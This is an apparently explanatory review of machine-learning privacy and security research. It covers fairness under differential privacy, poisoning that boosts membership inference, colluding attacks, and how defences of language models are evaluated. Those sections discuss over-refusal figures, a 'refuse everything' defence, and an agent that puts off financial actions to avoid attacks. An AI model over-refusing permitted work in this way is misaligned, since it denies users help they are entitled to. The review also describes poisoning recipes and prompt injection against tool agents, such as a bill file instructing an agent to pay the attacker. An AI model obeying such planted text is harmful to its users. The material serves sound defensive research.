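*How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) may matter more in practice. It shows that on data with a long tail of rare cases, an algorithm can't combine high overall accuracy, strict privacy and high accuracy on minority groups. This fits Feldman's argument that accurate learning on such data requires memorization. Sanyal and colleagues also find that accepting lower overall accuracy can restore fairness under strict privacy. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) describes a frontier between privacy, utility and fairness, where improving one eventually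 reduces another.

Developers can choose a point on this frontier in several ways. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019) gives two algorithms that combine differential privacy with equalized odds. The simpler one adjusts a trained model's decisions by group. The other builds fairness into training, and the resulting model doesn't need each applicant's group at decision time.

Other methods in Duddu and colleagues' survey change how DP-SGD clips gradients, so that clipping suppresses minority records less. Others add different amounts of noise for different groups, but the surveyed versions work only for simpler models such as logistic regression. Another method adds a fairness penalty to DP-SGD and estimates the disparity between groups on public data, which saves the privacy budget for training. This works only if the public data represents the people the model will be used on.

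Without suitable public data, measuring fairness also uses up privacy budget, and the measurements are least accurate for small groups. Suppose a lender privately counts how many creditworthy applicants its model approves in each group, using a privacy budget of 1. The usual method adds random noise that changes the count by about one person on average. This shifts the measured approval rate by 0.02 percentage points in a group of 5,000, but by 2 points in a group of 50. Halving the budget to strengthen privacy doubles the error in the smaller group to 4 points.

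## When one attack strengthens another

Attackers can combine methods, but most evaluations run each attack separately. These evaluations therefore underestimate the risk when one attack makes another more successful.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies poisoning followed by membership inference. The attacker adds some records to the training data once, and afterwards can only query the trained model about someone else's record.

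The attacker needs the original record to make as much difference as possible to the model's answer. Adding correct copies of it would not help, because the model would then be confident about that record whether or not the original was there. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a majority vote among the most similar training records. The attacker can arrange the added records so that the correct label wins by one vote if the original is present and loses by one if it isn't, so the model's answer reveals with certainty whether the original was in the training data.

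A similar method works on neural networks, which don't count votes. Tramèr and colleagues added copies of the target image to the training data, all with the same wrong label, which made the correctly labelled original an outlier with a large influence on the model. For one photograph of a ship, unpoisoned models had at least 99.98% confidence in the right label, whether or not they had trained on the photograph. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained on the original, and at most 2.4% for models trained without it.

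They ran LiRA on 250 random CIFAR-10 images, using 128 models, and tested other privacy attacks as well:

| Attack | Measurement | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, 8 copies per target | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 7% | 59% |
| Membership inference, half of all data poisoned | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 9% | 16% |
| Inferring sex from a census model, 16 copies | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 1% | 30% |
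| Extracting a six-digit secret from a language model | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 |

Eight copies make up about 0.03% of the training data. The models' test accuracy fell from 92% to 88% when all 250 targets were attacked at once, with up to 4,000 poisoned records. In the second row, the attacker has no particular target and tries to expose everyone else's records. The last row assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who also chooses the text that comes before the secret.

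Poisoning mostly harms people who were safe before. Adding four poisoned copies raised the true positive rate from 0.1% to 43% for the 5% of images that were hardest to attack, but hardly changed it for the easiest 5%, where it was already 73%. An auditor who uses an ordinary attack to find the most exposed people would therefore miss many people whom a poisoner could expose.

Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 poisoned copies of each target, applying a single confidence threshold to all images identified 43% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, without any shadow models. The same threshold did no better than chance on unpoisoned models.

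Differential privacy limits this attack too, because the guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one. Poisoning can also help an auditor test a claimed privacy budget. The first row of the table implies lower bounds on that budget of ln 70 (about 4.2) without poisoning and ln 590 (about 6.4) with it. If a developer claimed a budget of 5 for such a model, only the audit with poisoning would show that the claim was false.

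Capping the loss that each record can contribute to training is a simpler defence, but its effect depends on the attack. A moderate cap made the targeted attack much less effective, and with the cap in place, using more than one copy improved the model's privacy. The same cap had no effect on the attack that poisons half the data.

Poisoning can also make membership inference less reliable. When Tramèr and colleagues gave each copy a different wrong label, the attack did worse at low false positive rates than it did without poisoning. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) caused such failures deliberately. Their poisoner wants a membership test on a language model to give the wrong answer, for example to support a baseless copyright claim. The poisoning made several tests do much worse than random guessing. The paper also proves a trade-off between a test's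 accuracy on clean data and its robustness to poisoning.

### A framework for predicting collusion

The 2026 survey by Duddu and colleagues extends the idea to other pairs of attacks and to two attackers who cooperate. It distinguishes two ways the first attack can help the second.

In the first, someone poisons the training data to change the factors behind memorization, and a later attacker exploits the change. The survey uses three of the factors from the group's earlier framework: tail length, distinguishability between datasets and distinguishability between demographic groups. It leaves out factors such as model capacity, which a poisoner can't easily change without being noticed.

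In the second, both attacks take place after training, and the first supplies knowledge that the second needs:

| First attack | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Altered inputs, which show where the decision boundary lies |
| Membership inference, data reconstruction | Records from the training data |
| Attribute inference, distribution inference | The make-up of the training data |
| Model extraction | A working copy of the model, or its architecture |

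Most of these attacks rely on shadow models or other substitutes for the target, and each item in the table can make a substitute more accurate.

To predict whether two attackers could usefully collude, an evaluator looks for a factor that the first attack changes and the second depends on. If the first attack increases the factor, the evaluator predicts useful collusion when the increase helps the second attack and no useful collusion when it hinders the second attack. If the attacks share no such factor, the evaluator can't make a prediction this way.

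Using the guideline, the survey marks 36 of 37 combinations of risks as having potential for collusion. Seven of the 37 are poisoning followed by another risk, and the other 30 are ordered pairs of the six attacks that take place after training. The only negative prediction is for poisoning followed by model extraction, because a longer tail makes a model harder to copy. One of the 36 positive predictions, attribute inference followed by distribution inference, doesn't follow from the survey's tables, which list no shared factor for that pair.

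Earlier studies had covered 18 of the 37 combinations, and the guideline agrees with all of them. This agreement is weak support, because Duddu and colleagues searched for papers using phrases such as "poisoning increases" followed by the name of the second attack, which is likely to miss studies where the first attack weakened the second. The upward arrows for poisoning describe what a poisoner can achieve when trying to strengthen a second attack, so they don't conflict with Mangaokar and colleagues' results, where the poisoner wanted to weaken it.

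### Five predictions tested

Duddu and colleagues tested five of the 19 unexplored combinations. The table gives one result for each, except for membership inference, where it gives both datasets:

| First attack → second attack | Measurement | Second attack alone | With help from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning → model extraction | Fidelity, CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 40.1% |
| Model extraction → distribution inference | Accuracy, CelebA (47.5% or 52.5%) | 55.0% | 98.5% |
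| Data reconstruction → membership inference | TPR at 1% FPR, two datasets | 1.5% and 2.5% | 3.5% and 2.8% |
| Data reconstruction → attribute inference | AUC, CelebA | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Data reconstruction → distribution inference | Accuracy, CelebA (50% or 90%) | 63.4% | 87.7% |

The percentages in brackets are the two proportions of one sex that the attacker tries to tell apart.

All five results match the predictions, but always predicting collusion would have been right for four of them. The one prediction of no collusion is therefore the most informative test, but its result is hard to interpret. Poisoning cut the CIFAR-100 model's own accuracy from 62% to 34%, so the thief was copying a badly damaged model. The paper gives the share of poisoned records as 0.05% to 0.2% in one place and 5% to 20% in another, and the larger figures fit this drop in accuracy better. The poisoner also planted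 an ordinary backdoor and did not try to help the thief. A poisoner who designed the records to help the thief might succeed.

The largest improvement came from using stolen copies of the target as shadow models for distribution inference. Even copies with a different architecture raised accuracy to 96.5% on the harder CelebA task. However, the attack has to learn from shadow models whose proportions are known, and the paper doesn't explain how the attacker gets such models from a target whose proportion is unknown.

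In the other three experiments, the first attacker reconstructed training records and the second used them to replace part of their own data. Attribute and distribution inference generally improved as the share of replaced data grew from 25% to 75%. Membership inference peaked at 50% and then declined, perhaps because errors in the reconstructed images accumulated. Aalto SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) rates the potential for collusion as high in all three cases. This seems too strong for membership inference, since the test used 1,000 members and the smaller improvement amounts to finding three more of them.

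### What each attacker already has

Duddu and colleagues describe each attacker by seven characteristics: objective, role (such as data provider or client), willingness to break the rules of that role, ability to adjust queries in response to the model's answers, knowledge of the model, number of queries allowed, and knowledge of the training data.

Strengthening the first attacker generally makes collusion more useful, because the first attack works better and supplies more. Collusion can become less useful when the second attacker is stronger, because that attacker may already have what the first would supply. An attacker who can see the target's parameters doesn't need a stolen copy, and knowing only the architecture reduces that need. An attacker who already has all the training data gains nothing from reconstructed records. The revised guideline therefore counts only the needs that the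 second attacker can't meet alone. Duddu and colleagues worked out these effects from earlier research and did not vary the characteristics in their experiments.

This reasoning suggests a control that the reconstruction experiments lack, in which the first attacker simply gives the second the model's parameters. The first attacker could do this because it has full access to the model, including its gradients. Sharing access alone might provide some of the benefit attributed to combining attacks. A threat model for collusion should therefore list what each attacker has at the start and what they give each other.

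The same applies if two people divide the work in Tramèr and colleagues' *Truth Serum*, which assumes a single attacker. The poisoner would have to tell the other person which record to test, and also share the poisoned data if that person trains shadow models.

### Scoring a sequence of attacks

To measure the benefit of a sequence, an evaluator can run the second attack with and without the results of the first. If R₂ is the success of the second attack, the gain is

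$$\Gamma = R_2(\text{with the first attack's results})-R_2(\text{alone, with the same total resources})$$

The condition on resources matters because two attacks usually use more resources than one. Suppose a membership inference attack identifies 2% of members on its own and 6% with help from an evasion attack, at the same false positive rate. If it identifies 5% on its own when allowed as many extra queries as the evasion attack used, only one of the four extra percentage points comes from combining the attacks.

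Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, built a toolkit called CoAT to measure how much one attack helps another. The first attack can help before the second starts, while it runs, or afterwards by correcting its results. In one experiment, they measured how far an image had to change before a CIFAR-10 model mislabelled it, and gave this distance to a membership inference attack, whose accuracy rose from 66.4% to 85.1%. Such distances also raised the accuracy of distribution inference from 89% to 96%, an improvement that would otherwise have required at least 300 more shadow models. Expressing the gain as saved computation makes it easier to compare with the computation the first attack requires.

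A weak baseline can exaggerate how much one attack helps another. Liu and colleagues report that distribution inference raised the accuracy of attribute inference on one CIFAR-10 model from 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, to 89.4%. On the two other CIFAR-10 models, where attribute inference already worked without help, the gain was less than 2 percentage points. The baseline also seems unstable, because for one of those two models it is 90.5% in one table and 50.0% in another. Distribution inference helped by showing the attacker how to balance their data, so a fairer baseline would be an attribute inference attacker who balances the data without that help.

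Combining attacks can also weaken an attack. On CIFAR-10 models trained with differential privacy at a privacy budget of 10, adding the distances lowered the accuracy of distribution inference from 89% to 61%. A real attacker could ignore the unhelpful information, so an evaluator should report both the single attack's score and the combined score, and treat the higher one as the risk.

As with defences, the number of combinations grows quickly, and the six attacks form 120 ordered groups of three. In two examples from Liu and colleagues, a third attack added less than one percentage point to the accuracy of the best pair, so testing pairs first is reasonable. The guideline recommends nearly all of them, so it does little to narrow the choice. Duddu and colleagues released code that covers their five cases, and Aalto SSG suggests extending it into a library.

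### How realistic the assumptions are

There is little direct evidence that separate attackers collude against machine learning models. Duddu and colleagues state that such attackers already exist, but their examples come from cryptocurrency fraud and markets for stolen data. These examples show that criminals trade information when it is profitable, but not that anyone has found it worthwhile to trade reconstructed training records or stolen shadow models.

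However, one attacker can carry out both steps, so the risk doesn't depend on collusion. Liu and colleagues left poisoning out of their study because they consider it "overly strong" to assume an attacker who acts both during and after training. Their objection is reasonable for a model that a company trains on its own carefully checked records. It is less convincing for a model trained on text from public websites, where anyone can add material and later query the model. It is also less convincing when two hospitals train a model together, because each contributes data and has access to the model.

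The attack in *Truth Serum* still has demanding requirements. The attacker must know the target record before training, although a similar image works almost as well, lowering the true positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6. Tramèr and colleagues also didn't require the poisoned records to be hard to spot, so a developer who looks for near-identical images with contradictory labels might remove them. The untargeted version doesn't require knowing a target record, but the attacker has to supply half of the training data. This is plausible for one of two hospitals, but much less so for a single user of a large service.

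## Language models: measuring several risks at once

An evaluator can check a classifier's answer against the right label, and can do the same for a language model that only chooses a label, as in the Llama-3.2-3B backdoor experiment. When a model writes free text, the evaluator has to judge whether each response is harmful or biased, or reveals private information. For thousands of responses, evaluators usually use another model to do this. The defences also differ from those for classifiers. A developer may train the language model further, add instructions to its prompt or filter its inputs and outputs, and any of these can make it refuse requests it should answer.

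### Refusals and judges

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Evaluators report the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, often using XSTest, a set of harmless prompts designed to trigger refusals. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to the same model with different defences:

| Defence | Harmful requests answered (attack success) | Harmless requests refused (over-refusal) |
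|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3 |
| Filter A | 5 | 60 |
| Filter B | 8 | 5 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 100 |

Attack success doesn't count the harmless requests a defence refuses, so by that measure alone refusing everything is the best defence, and filter A beats filter B. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, filter A prevents three more harmful answers than filter B in every 100,000 requests, but it also refuses about 55,000 more harmless requests. That might be acceptable if the harmful answers concern biological weapons, but it is hard to justify if they contain swear words.

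Benchmark designers also have to decide how to count refusals. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark that counts a refusal as a wrong answer in its robustness tests but as a safe answer in its privacy tests. One version of a Llama 2 model seemed fairer to men and women when predicting incomes, mainly because it refused more than half of the questions about each.

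The judge can be wrong as well. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared two automatic judges with human labels on 200 responses. GPT-4o agreed with the humans 97% of the time, and a smaller classifier based on the Longformer model agreed 91% of the time. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

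The smaller classifier's kappa was 0.714, which implies a chance agreement of about 69%. With two labels, chance agreement is that high when about 80% of responses get the same label, so a judge that always chose that label would agree with people about 80% of the time.

Judge errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true attack success rate q is measured as

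$$\hat q = s\,q+f\,(1-q)$$

With s = 91% and f = 9%, a true rate of 40% is measured as 41.8%, but a true rate of 2% is measured as 10.6%. Even a perfect defence would have a measured rate of 9%. If s and f stay the same, the measured effect of a defence is the true effect multiplied by s − f, here 0.82. But a defence can also change how the model writes, and if the judge misclassifies a new style of refusal, the measured risk may change when the true risk hasn't.

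### Benchmarks that cover many risks

Researchers build a multi-risk benchmark by choosing the dimensions, collecting test prompts for each, scoring the responses and averaging the scores within each dimension. DecodingTrust, released in 2023 to test OpenAI's GPT models, has eight dimensions: toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness. It converts every result to a scale from 0 to 100. TrustLLM followed in 2024 with six dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. *TrustLDM* (2026) reports that TrustLLM covered 16 open and closed models.

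Later benchmarks mostly extend this approach to other kinds of model or use. *TrustLDM* tests diffusion language models, which generate text differently from ordinary chatbots. MultiTrust-X, described in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), tests models that process images as well as text. It uses the same dimensions as TrustLLM except ethics, leaving five. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) assesses models for mental health use on eight dimensions, including whether they recognise a crisis. It tests six specialised models and six general ones, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which both date from 2025 and are already behind the models now in use.

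Some of the latest published scores come from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (small language models). They used TrustLLM's tests for four dimensions and averaged the results:

| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74.0 | 60.2 | 59.4 | 70.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3 | 49.2 | 71.6 | 36.0 | 59.5 |
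| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5 | 40.9 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8 | 41.5 | 67.1 | 28.3 | 55.2 |

The smaller model has the higher average trustworthiness score in both families. Without the fairness column, the larger model averages higher in both, by 67.4 to 64.5 for Llama and 64.1 to 62.6 for Qwen. The smaller models' lead therefore depends on fairness, but a reader who saw only the overall averages might conclude that size harms trustworthiness in general.

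Lin and colleagues recommend compressing a larger model rather than using a small one, and claim that the compressed models do better on every dimension. Their own figures contradict this for privacy, where a model with 360 million parameters scores 48.6 and a compressed Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 40.4.

None of these scores shows what a defence does, because the models differ in size, training data and several defences at once.

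A before-and-after test of one model avoids this problem, but its result depends on how the evaluator expresses the change. UniComp converts every metric so that higher is better, then reports the share of the original score that the model keeps. Meng and colleagues, who measured side effects of language-model defences, report the relative change in risk. If attack success rises from 6% to 12%, the model keeps 88/94, or about 94%, of its original safety under UniComp's method, while risk increases by 100% under Meng and colleagues' method. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by publishing the attack success rates before and after the change.

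### Preference training

Developers train most chatbots on human preferences, using pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested the effects on four models with up to seven billion parameters. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained it on the pairs, using either PPO, which relies on a separate model to score responses, or DPO, which doesn't. The overall changes were:

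| Measure | Before → after |
|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Below 40% → above 80% |
| Immoral actions not recognised as immoral | 56.8% → 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
| Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions | Down by a quarter |
| Leakage of private details | Up by 12% |
| Toxicity | No clear change |

The worse result on stereotypes and the better one on ethics could both result from a model simply learning to say yes more often. The stereotype test counts how often the model says yes when asked whether it agrees with each of 1,152 biased statements. The ethics test counts an error each time the model says no when asked whether one of 983 immoral actions is against human morality.

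Li and colleagues suggest that preference training makes models more likely to agree with users, but they apply this explanation only to the stereotype results. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement is real. A tendency to say yes can't explain the loss of truthfulness, because in that test the model chooses among four or five answers.

Testing after each stage also showed that most of the increase in bias and the loss of truthfulness came from the first stage, fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Most of the extra privacy leakage came from the second stage, PPO or DPO.

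### Compression

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, either by pruning some of its parameters or by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Compression for this purpose can undo the effects of a defence, although it is not a defence itself, and developers may compress a model after its safety tests.

Hong, Duan and colleagues used DecodingTrust to test a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. With four bits per parameter, no dimension's score fell by more than five points, and the ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 under GPTQ, a common quantization method. With three bits, GPTQ lowered the toxicity score by about 50 points but accuracy on a general knowledge test by only about eight, so testing general knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage. The three-bit model answered 80% of the prompts in the toxicity test, compared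 with 10% to 60% for the less compressed versions.

Newer results are less favourable to four-bit models. Von Rad and colleagues found that GPTQ preserved 99.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's score on knowledge tests but only 84% of its safety score and 77% of its fairness score. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, truthfulness, robustness and ethics tended to fall along with general performance, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. The correlations with general performance were not statistically significant for safety (−0.04), privacy (0.33) or fairness (0.36). But with only 17 combinations, the 95% interval for fairness runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.7, so a strong relationship is possible. Because general performance may not predict these three risks, developers should test them directly.

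Two research groups can also get different results for the same compressed model. Von Rad and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B kept 72% of its fairness score after four-bit GPTQ compression, while Lin and colleagues report a slight rise in their fairness score, from 28.3 to 29.2. Both groups used tests from TrustLLM, but chose somewhat different ones and combined them differently.

Von Rad and colleagues divide each new score by the original and average the ratios, which gives great weight to tests where the original score was low. If scores of 4, 60 and 80 become 1, 60 and 80, the average score falls from 48 to 47, a loss of 2%, but the average ratio is 75%, a loss of 25%.

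Developers can also train a model to write shorter reasoning before it answers. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that this usually worsens at least one dimension of trustworthiness, but which one depends on the model and the method. However, one version trained with DPO stayed close to the original on all three dimensions measured.

### Safety training and reasoning ability

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Training them to refuse harmful requests can make them worse at solving problems, a loss that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, named after the title of their paper. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance J from the original parameters θ₀ to the safety-trained parameters θ, or zero if performance does not fall:

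$$\mathrm{Tax}=\max\big(0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\big)$$

Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safety examples. One training set, DirectRefusal, gives a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning. For the model s1.1-32B, they report:

| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
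| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 percentage points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. After DirectRefusal, the model reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. In another model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a science test from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers.

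DirectRefusal may have damaged reasoning by teaching the model to think briefly about every topic. Training on 1,000 harmless examples with equally short thoughts would test this. The harmful-answer rates also favour DirectRefusal, because its examples and the test questions both come from the BeaverTails collection. The experiment did not measure over-refusal. One question that Huang and colleagues describe as malicious asks for "the f word" in Spanish, which a language learner might reasonably want to know.

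Some of the accuracy a model loses after defensive training may not reflect weaker reasoning. *SecOPD* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, manually checked 46 maths problems that were marked correct for the original model and wrong for the defended one. Only four were reasoning errors. In 12 cases the defended model's answer was correct, but the automatic grader failed to extract it or rejected its format. In another 20, the final answer belonged to an unrelated problem, and in the remaining 10 the model didn't finish its answer properly. Those last 30 are real failures for a user, but fixing them may not require restoring the model's reasoning.

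Researchers are trying to reduce the safety tax. *SAVeR²* selects safety examples of moderate difficulty and rewards responses that a program can verify. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Meng and colleagues used a similar idea to limit side effects on other risks.

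### Unlearning and other defences

Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge or records from a model. Meng and colleagues applied two unlearning methods for privacy, NPO and RMU, to models of different sizes. The relative changes in four other risks show no consistent pattern:

| Method and model | Compliance with harmful requests | Over-refusal | Toxicity | Agreement with stereotypes |
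|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama-3.2-1B | +35.2% | −5.8% | +19.4% | −23.0% |
| NPO, Llama-3.1-8B | −12.4% | +7.8% | +8.7% | +4.8% |
| RMU, Llama-3.2-1B | −8.4% | +8.1% | −4.9% | −14.5% |
| RMU, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5% | −3.2% | +1.5% | +2.3% |

The measured side effect also depends on the strength of the test. A third method, Safe Unlearning, aims to make models refuse harmful requests. It did not change how often a Mistral model complied with direct requests for private information. But when Meng and colleagues tried to extract email addresses the model had memorized, leakage was 60% higher than before the defence.

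The defences tested included preference training, model editing and DP-SGD. Across 32 defended models, 128 of 166 comparisons (77%) showed a statistically significant change in risk, with 83 increases and 45 decreases. The 166 comparisons exclude some in which the initial risk was very low.

Each significance test behind the 77% figure compares five runs of the same two models, with different random seeds for generating text. The test can show that the two models behave differently, but not whether retraining with the same defence would produce the same difference. Almost any further training might produce a detectable change.

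Meng and colleagues partly address this by giving four control models a similar amount of training on harmless maths problems. NPO increased the smaller Llama's compliance with harmful requests by 35%, while maths training reduced it by 6%. In another case, a fairness defence increased compliance by 56% and maths training increased it by 20%, so more than a third of the defence's increase could come from further training of any kind. They chose the four cases because risk had risen, so we can't tell from them how many of the other changes the defences caused.

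### Agents that use tools

A language-model agent can act through tools such as email or a bank account, so a prompt injection can make it take harmful actions as well as write harmful text. AgentDojo, released in 2024, tests this by pairing ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file containing the bill also contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. *SecOPD* lists 949 such pairs in version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo, covering office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack.

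AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no injection.
- Utility under attack is the share of user tasks that it completes when there is one.
- Attack success is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent can pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker, so the last two measures overlap. Suppose that in 100 attacked cases, the agent completes the user's task in 70, the attacker's goal in 20, and both in 15. It then completes the user's task without also completing the attacker's goal in only 55 cases, a figure that none of the three measures gives.

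*CT0* (2026) tested several guards on 32 user tasks and two fixed attacks. S1 and S2 are two modes of the paper's own model:

| Guard | User tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 of 32 | 16 of 64 |
| S1 | 13 of 32 | 4 of 64 |
| S2 | 22 of 32 | 2 of 64 |

S1 stopped the agent from completing ten ordinary tasks, so it is less effective than it first appears. A simple filter based on fixed text patterns blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of 64 user tasks under attack, compared with 42 without the filter. The sample is too small for the difference between two and four successful attacks to mean much.

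*AutoDojo* (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced this rate to zero, but also cut utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated by AutoDojo succeeded 8.2% of the time despite the filter, more often than the fixed attack had without it. Like adaptive attacks on other language-model defences, this result shows that a defence can stop every fixed attack in a test and still fail against adaptive ones.

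Attack success also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. With no defence, AutoDojo's attacks on Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded in 66.7% of the banking tasks that gave the agent the most freedom and in 13.9% of those that specified everything. A benchmark with mostly precise instructions would therefore make the same agent look safer.

An agent can also avoid attacks by doing nothing. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but it often put off financial actions when the instructions left out details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act. They also counted failed attempts in which the agent tried the harmful action but got the details wrong. AgentDojo's strict measure excludes these attempts.

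### Leaked test questions and changing models

Public benchmarks can end up in training data. A model that has seen the questions may give the approved answers without behaving the same way elsewhere, which makes its score too high. Comparing the same model before and after a defence removes part of this error, because both versions had the same original training. The comparison doesn't help if the defence's own training data contains the test questions or close variants. Evaluators should search that data for the test questions and add some newly written questions to the test.

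A test of memorized email addresses requires addresses that were in the training data. Otherwise, a model will look private because it never saw them. Meng and colleagues use addresses from the Enron emails, a large public collection, so their test is most informative for models trained on that collection.

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, which makes results from different dates hard to compare. Suppose an evaluator measures 10% attack success in March without a filter and 6% in June with one. If attack success in June is also 6% without the filter, the filter did not reduce attack success. An evaluator should test the model with and without the filter in the same period, record the exact model version and save the responses.

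The studies of preference training, compression, safety training and unlearning all used models with public parameters, so others can retest the same models. However, the tools used to judge the responses may change. Li and colleagues and Meng and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, an online service, and von Rad and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge some of their tests. Anyone who repeats these measurements should score the old and new responses with the same version of the judge.
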